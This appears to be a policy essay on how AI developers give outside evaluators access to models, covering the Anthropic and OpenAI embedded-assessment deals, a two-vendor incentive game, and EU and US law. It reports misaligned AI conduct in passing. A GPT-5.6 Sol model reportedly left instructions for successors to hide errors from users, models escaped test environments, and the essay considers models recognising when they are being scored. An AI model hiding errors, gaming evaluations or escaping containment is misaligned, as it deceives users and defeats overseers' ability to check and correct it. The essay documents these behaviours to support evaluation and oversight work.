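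METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a large improvement on the terms of the summer review at OpenAI, because readers can at least learn whether the evaluator objects.

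According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture from the evaluators because it fears leaks, since they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes really justify it. METR has also separated the six-person team from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

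Anthropic won't routinely show the architecture even to six people in its own offices using its own computers. This exclusion makes an otherwise generous offer less convincing, so Anthropic's concern about revealing the architecture is probably sincere. It also suggests that Anthropic is less likely to adopt a service like NDIF, which exposes the architecture to its users. A fixed menu of experiments would fit Anthropic's terms much better.

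It isn't clear whether METR's team can read activations. Anthropic's own tests sometimes use them, so the team's tools might too. But giving the team raw values from every layer would undermine the exclusion of model parameters.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business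 of the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. He says large banks have teams of examiners with rotating staff, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but Krell's point about volume is fair, since the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the same trouble. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic itself chose METR.

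### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the evaluation, including source code, training data, documentation and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

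The full list goes further than Anthropic's offer because source code can reveal an architecture, but each assessor gets only the items that its own project needs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that Apollo will be able to send queries to checkpoints and METR will be able to sample their answers. Nobody has announced that any assessor will take away a copy of the parameters.

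Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control of them or their successors. OpenAI has already found one worrying case, according to UA.News. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice it in the models' reasoning.

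Mother Jones emphasises that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", but OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo that applies the same rule to publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

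Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for proof in the system's records. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to publish undocumented information from employees.

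METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits. It can sample checkpoints, read transcripts from training and tests, and inspect the records of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the study is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. The two have also made a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

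Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' full reasoning text. They can ask for more access, and will report publicly what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

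OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because those may be the newest and most capable models. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace.

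The table compares the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in October and November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Internal systems, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Models during training | Checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
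| Access to internals | Unclear; architecture excluded | Reasoning text, but no announced access to activations | Yes | Transcripts and monitoring records, but no announced access to activations | Reasoning text, but no announced access to activations |
| Control over staff | Anthropic's employees may talk to METR as to a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
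| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Unclear | Unclear | Non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Payment | Unclear, though Anthropic requires financial independence | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
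| Length | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |

### Goodfire and access to internals

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI matters most for interpretability, because it is the only one of the five that openly gives outsiders access to a model's internals. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and AuditBench used its sparse autoencoders. In a passage of its announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI says that Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its own software to analyse what happens inside the models. IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, reports that the researchers will have access to internal signals from training runs. They will look for known risks and for unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's usual monitoring might miss.

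For example, a model might learn during training to recognise when a program is scoring its answers, without ever mentioning it in its output. Researchers could run a probe for that recognition on each checkpoint, find when the signal first appeared, and look at what the model was being trained on just before.

OpenAI has therefore decided to let Goodfire, another company, study values inside models that OpenAI is still training. This means OpenAI can't consistently claim that activations are too sensitive for any outsider to see. Goodfire could pose a risk to OpenAI's trade secrets, because Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025 and its managers hope to sell their technology to several AI developers. A university researcher studying how GPT-5 keeps track of names seems a much smaller commercial threat.

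OpenAI most likely treats Goodfire differently because it gets more in return. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, and they will use the findings to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but it isn't clear who decides what gets published. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. His view seems right, because an assessment meant mainly for a company's own researchers can make its models safer without telling the public much about whether they are safe.

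OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with the company several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's summary of that story, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or making some other commercial arrangement. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. The two sides didn't reach a deal, because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent.

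If the report is right, OpenAI highly values understanding its models' internals, at least when something has gone wrong. This supports the view that vendors could gain from letting more people study those internals. But the talks also make Goodfire less suitable as an independent assessor. OpenAI has tried to buy Goodfire, which hopes to sell to OpenAI and its rivals and so has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess.

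### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics immediately said that the pilot fell short of Altman's "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well discourage an employee with a serious concern from speaking up.

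Mother Jones argued that an assessment isn't independent if the company decides what the assessors can investigate and gives each different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but its account of the terms comes mostly from the assessors' own announcements.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

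The critics are right that the pilot falls short of OpenAI's promise, though Ahmad may well be right about the tools and models. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the commitment, but he thinks people should welcome it because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to choose any. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI had still not met that pledge when he wrote on 28 November. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

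### Chosen parties and open access

These agreements give selected organisations access under contract, but none creates a service that researchers could apply to use. The companies choose the assessors and agree a subject with them, usually a claim about the company's own safety. Anthropic has six METR researchers in its offices, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI, far fewer than a shared service like NDIF can admit. A doctoral student who suspects that Claude represents legal rules differently from Llama has no obvious way to test this through any of these programmes.

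The agreements weaken some of the vendors' objections to a broader service. Companies that lend outsiders computers and bind them by contract evidently think that trade secrets can survive limited disclosure. They have also shown outsiders unreleased models, so they don't consider all such access an unacceptable safety risk. In Reuters' account, people close to the talks described disagreements over intellectual property and publication, and said nothing about evaluators misusing the models. But a company can vet and supervise six people far more closely than several hundred, so its willingness to admit six is only weak evidence that it would admit hundreds.

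Publication terms may be harder to settle for interpretability researchers than they have been for auditors. An auditor can often remove the evidence from a report and still publish a useful conclusion, such as that a model hides its mistakes more often than the company believed. The conclusion of an interpretability paper is usually a description of the mechanism itself. Wang and colleagues' study of names in GPT-2 small is valuable because it identifies what particular attention heads do. If OpenAI had redacted everything that revealed the architecture, readers would have learned little more than that the model usually gets the name right.

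## What would lead a vendor to join a shared service

A vendor that let qualified researchers apply to study its models' internals would pay most of the costs itself, while its competitors would share many of the benefits. A company could therefore believe the research is worth doing and still leave it to others. Customers, insurers and governments could change that by rewarding vendors that join a shared service or penalising those that refuse.

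### Benefits and costs

The most direct benefit is outside research on the vendor's own model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, credits outside assessors with "methodological independence, specialized expertise, and fresh perspectives", though it doesn't think they can replace a company's own safety work. Much of this applies to academics too. For example, an outside team might find that Anthropic's probes for test awareness in Mythos Preview respond to the formal style of test questions instead. Anthropic would want to know that before relying on the probes to decide whether to release a model.

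Joining could also make a vendor more credible. Brundage and colleagues argue that customers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist, and that independent verification would encourage investment, especially in high-stakes industries. A firm planning to spend two years building a hospital product on a vendor's model might prefer one that many researchers have examined. But interpretability research provides this reassurance less directly than an audit. For example, a paper on how a model represents drug names would help an insurer only a little in estimating how likely the model is to cause a claim.

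Chips and salaries are probably the smallest costs. As an illustration, a vendor might reserve 64 chips, enough to hold two copies of a trillion-parameter model, at the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, and assign five engineers who cost $500,000 a year each. The service would cost about $3.6 million a year, or half an hour of revenue at the rate Anthropic had reportedly reached by August 2026. The real cost of the chips is higher if the vendor is short of them, and experienced staff may also be scarce. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies adopt standard terms and appoint one person to deal with evaluators, so that they spend less time negotiating.

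The risks of leaks and embarrassment probably matter more. A vendor that opens its model will be the subject of critical papers, while a rival whose closed model has the same fault stays out of the news. The public benefits from those papers, so joining could be bad for the vendor's business even when it would be good for society.

Companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires, but mostly for shallow ones on terms they could influence. Charnock and colleagues infer from this volunteering that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh its drawbacks, but it is weak evidence for that.

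A vendor can sometimes negotiate lower costs by offering auditors more data or computing power instead of access to a model's internals, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. But that wouldn't help an interpretability researcher who studies the internals themselves.

### A two-vendor example

The numbers in this example are invented. Vendors A and B each decide whether to join a shared service. Joining costs a vendor 5. The resulting research is worth 3 to each vendor, even one that refused to join, because researchers publish methods that both can use and the public trusts AI products a little more.

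| | B joins | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| A refuses | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both join, each gains 3 from its own decision and 3 from the other's but loses 5, for a net gain of 1. Yet each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If B joins, A gets 3 by refusing and only 1 by joining. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and loses 2 by joining. So both refuse and get nothing, although both would prefer that both join. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

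A reward of more than 2 for joining reverses the decision. With a reward of 2.5, A gets 3.5 by joining if B joins, which beats 3, and 0.5 if B refuses, which beats 0. A penalty of 2.5 for refusing has the same effect. In general, if joining costs c and is worth b to the joiner, the reward or penalty has to exceed

c − b

Adding more vendors makes cooperation more valuable but doesn't remove the incentive to drop out. If six vendors all joined, each would gain 6 × 3 − 5 = 13, but any one of them could gain 2 more by leaving.

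Government money is only one way to make joining worthwhile. If a fixed menu of experiments and tight quotas cut the cost of joining from 5 to 4, a reward of just over 1 would be enough. If the cost fell below 3, each vendor would join without any reward. Customers could also make joining worthwhile. Suppose a vendor that joins alone takes business worth 2.5 from its rival. It then gets 0.5 instead of −2, and the rival gets 0.5 instead of 3, so both do better by joining.

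A penalty affects a vendor's decision only in proportion to the chance of incurring it. If a vendor has a one in twenty chance of paying a fine of 20, the expected cost is 1, which is too little to change its decision.

Vendors that face the same choice every year might manage without any outside pressure. Suppose each joins only as long as the other does. Dropping out then brings 3 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while staying in brings 1 every year. If a vendor values a gain next year at δ times the same gain this year, staying in is at least as good when

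1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3

which means that δ must be at least two thirds. Many companies are probably that patient. But each has to be able to see whether the other is really taking part, and a vendor could technically join while offering a slow service with a two-year-old model.

The example assumes that a joiner's rival benefits as much as the joiner. If the benefits were mostly private, as they seem to be in OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, b would be larger for the joiner and the dilemma might disappear. Academics publish for everyone, so a vendor has less reason to pay for their access.

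### Pressure from buyers and insurers

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the most capable AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. The same approach could work for research access. If a health ministry bought models only from vendors with a research service, a vendor that refused would lose the contract, without any need for fines. The ministry would need a choice of suppliers, though, because the vendor of the only model that was good enough could refuse and still expect to win the contract.

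Insurers could apply similar pressure if they covered the relevant risks. Some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, and to require AI companies that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that has to pay for a model's failures has a reason to charge less when outsiders have examined the model. It would probably ask for an audit first, because insurers know how to use a pass or fail result.

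Companies can weaken this kind of pressure by choosing a lenient auditor. To prevent that, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A research service would need similar safeguards. Otherwise, a vendor could collect the reward for joining while admitting only researchers it expected to be friendly.

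### The European Union's power to inspect models

The European Union comes closest to penalising a company for withholding its model's internals. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Under the Act's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the company has provided insufficient information. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model.

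Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access may extend to the source code, the parameters and the machines that host the model. It may also include "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which sounds very much like reading and altering activations. The Commission can ask for all the access the company's own employees have. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

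These powers are for the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a doctoral student can't apply to use them. An interpretability researcher could answer a call for experts or join the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, but would then be working on the Commission's questions. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. University researchers may therefore have an advantage over non-profits that regularly work with vendors.

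Article 92 makes no exception for trade secrets, but Article 78 requires the people who apply the act to keep them confidential, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* extends that duty to "all parties involved". The July regulation binds appointed experts to the same duty, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. These protections are a reasonable answer to a vendor that fears disclosure to competitors, since information can remain a trade secret when it is disclosed to people who have to keep it confidential.

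Vendors have more reason to worry about a provision that lets the Commission require a company to switch off any logs that could record what the evaluators do. This prevents the company from learning what the evaluators are looking for and preparing an answer. It also removes one of the company's best ways of noticing theft, so the company has to rely on the evaluators' honesty and security.

Companies may also claim secrecy for things that aren't secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that calling a system's basic functions proprietary can interfere with the EU AI Act's transparency duties. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes in confidence to two narrower audiences, authorities and firms that build on the model, while the public gets a summary of the training data. Independent researchers have no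 category of their own, so they get what the public gets unless the Commission appoints them.

### The code of practice

Vendors are more likely to deal with outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice than under Article 92 of the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

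Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators should get adequate access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and the model's written reasoning. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators who need confidential commercial information must agree to protect it.

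A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process or was on the market before the code. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. This second exemption could become a loophole if a company offered terms that good evaluators wouldn't accept.

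In the code, "as appropriate" can refer to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. If they are right, a company could follow the code by offering access only to the model's text output for a minor update. It would be expected to give access to the model's activations only in unusual cases, such as a sudden jump in capability.

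Even so, the code reduces the extra burden of joining a research service. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their model's architecture for the AI Office, so they have already agreed to show a regulator information that Anthropic generally withholds from METR's team. They also agree to protect the parameters of unreleased models with measures such as limits on how fast data can leave an interface and, as appropriate, confidential computing. A company that has built these protections has done part of the work of securing a research service.

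Microsoft objected to some of this. In February 2025 its German arm sent the federal government *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, according to the Bundestag lobbying register's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Microsoft opposed giving evaluators enough time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access on request, because this went "far beyond" existing practice. It wanted the code to recognise alternatives such as rewards for people who report flaws. It also said that describing how a model's architecture departs from standard practice could reveal trade secrets.

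The final code changes the wording to "adequate" access but keeps the requirement for time, computing power and engineering support. Microsoft's complaint about resources suggests that a research service would meet resistance even if it posed no risk of theft.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also describes them as the first use of the new powers. Some of the questions were about independent evaluations and how models are monitored after release. Another set went to more than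 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She described requests for information as the usual first step and said investigations could follow.

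Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office first asks for information, can fine a company that answers incompletely or misleadingly, and can evaluate the model directly if the answers aren't enough. A vendor therefore has some reason to cooperate early, but it can satisfy the AI Office with documents and a few contracted evaluators. It faces no fine for refusing to open a service to other researchers, so the penalty for refusing in the two-vendor example is still zero.

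It is also unclear whether the act requires outside testing. Virkkunen told reporters that companies with very capable models must use external experts, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says that the act only recommends this. NPR seems closer to the legal position, because the detailed commitment to outside evaluators is in the voluntary code, and companies may comply with the act in other ways. A company that uses no outside evaluators can still expect Virkkunen's office to ask why.

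The AI Office may soon ask for more. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, with questions about what they should be able to publish, when a company may redact their findings, and how long they should wait before taking a job in the industry. Its examples of possible access include unreleased models, training data, deployment logs and incident records, but not activations, although the list isn't meant to be complete.

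### American laws and promises

American measures rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report that covers their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It gives outsiders no right to examine a model. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers can at least see that a company has withheld something, which the public couldn't do with the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring.

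Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, which covers only "critical safety incidents". The law defines these around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The European code, by contrast, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither state's law gives a vendor much reason to let researchers read activations.

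Two other Californian bills concern auditing. Under an early version of SB 813, state-approved private organisations would have certified developers, and a certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators could offer the same defence to vendors that join a research service, although this might make it harder for people harmed by those vendors' models to win compensation. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. A register could help a vendor decide whom to trust, but it wouldn't oblige the vendor to admit anyone.

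Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates for outside evaluations would change this. SecureBio's experience supports him. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, but gave it four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard stating that at least 20 are often necessary. As Kokotajlo says, a mandate would have to specify how extensive the evaluations should be, because a company could otherwise satisfy the law with another four-day test.

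Illinois's SB 315 is such a mandate, although NPR reported that none existed. Goyal and colleagues note that proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Even a strict audit law might do little for interpretability, because an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan may need documents and interviews more than activations.

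The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on promises. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The government signalled that it would not regulate the companies for now.

A voluntary pledge doesn't change the payoffs in the two-vendor example unless breaking it hurts the company. The accord could still help, because it commits several rivals at once and critics can compare what each one does. But a company can keep this pledge by having one auditor review its procedures, without letting anyone study its models' internals.

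### How Europe gives researchers access to platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already makes very large online platforms and search engines open confidential data to researchers they didn't choose. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request.

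The platform then has 15 days to object, and a trade secret is a valid reason if access would seriously endanger the secret's protection. But the platform has to propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator decides within another 15 days. The act's preamble adds that commercial interests should not lead a platform to refuse data the research needs.

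| Measure | Who gets access | Does it reach a model's internals? | Treatment of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes, and it can include the parameters | No exception, but the evaluators owe confidentiality |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the company appoints | "As appropriate" | Evaluators agree to protect them |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the public gets reports | No | The company may redact them but has to explain why |
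| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | No known commitment | Presumably left to each contract |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a regulator | Designed for platform data | The platform may object but has to offer an alternative |

Harrington and Vermeulen argued in 2024 that Article 40 could already cover AI models that Microsoft, Google and Meta build into their large platforms. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had by then asked Microsoft for data about its Copilot assistant, including how the public used it. Such data could show what people ask an assistant, but not how the underlying model produces its answers.

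The procedure would suit a dispute over model internals well. Suppose a researcher wants to compare how Claude and Llama represent legal rules, and Anthropic objects that access to every layer would reveal Claude's architecture. Under a rule like Article 40, Anthropic couldn't refuse just by citing a secret. It would have to propose an alternative that protected the secret, such as training the researcher's probe on its own servers and returning only the accuracy. The regulator would decide whether that was enough to answer the researcher's question.

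Harrington and Vermeulen wanted policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme for AI models, which would also stop vendors from choosing the researchers. The programme would need regulators who understand interpretability well enough to judge a proposed alternative. It would also need a broader purpose than Article 40's, because a study of how a model keeps track of names may have no obvious connection to a systemic risk.

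The other difference is cost. A platform that answers a request under Article 40 mostly hands over data it already has, while a vendor would have to run new experiments on chips it could otherwise use for customers. A law that required vendors to run these experiments would have to settle who pays for the computing.
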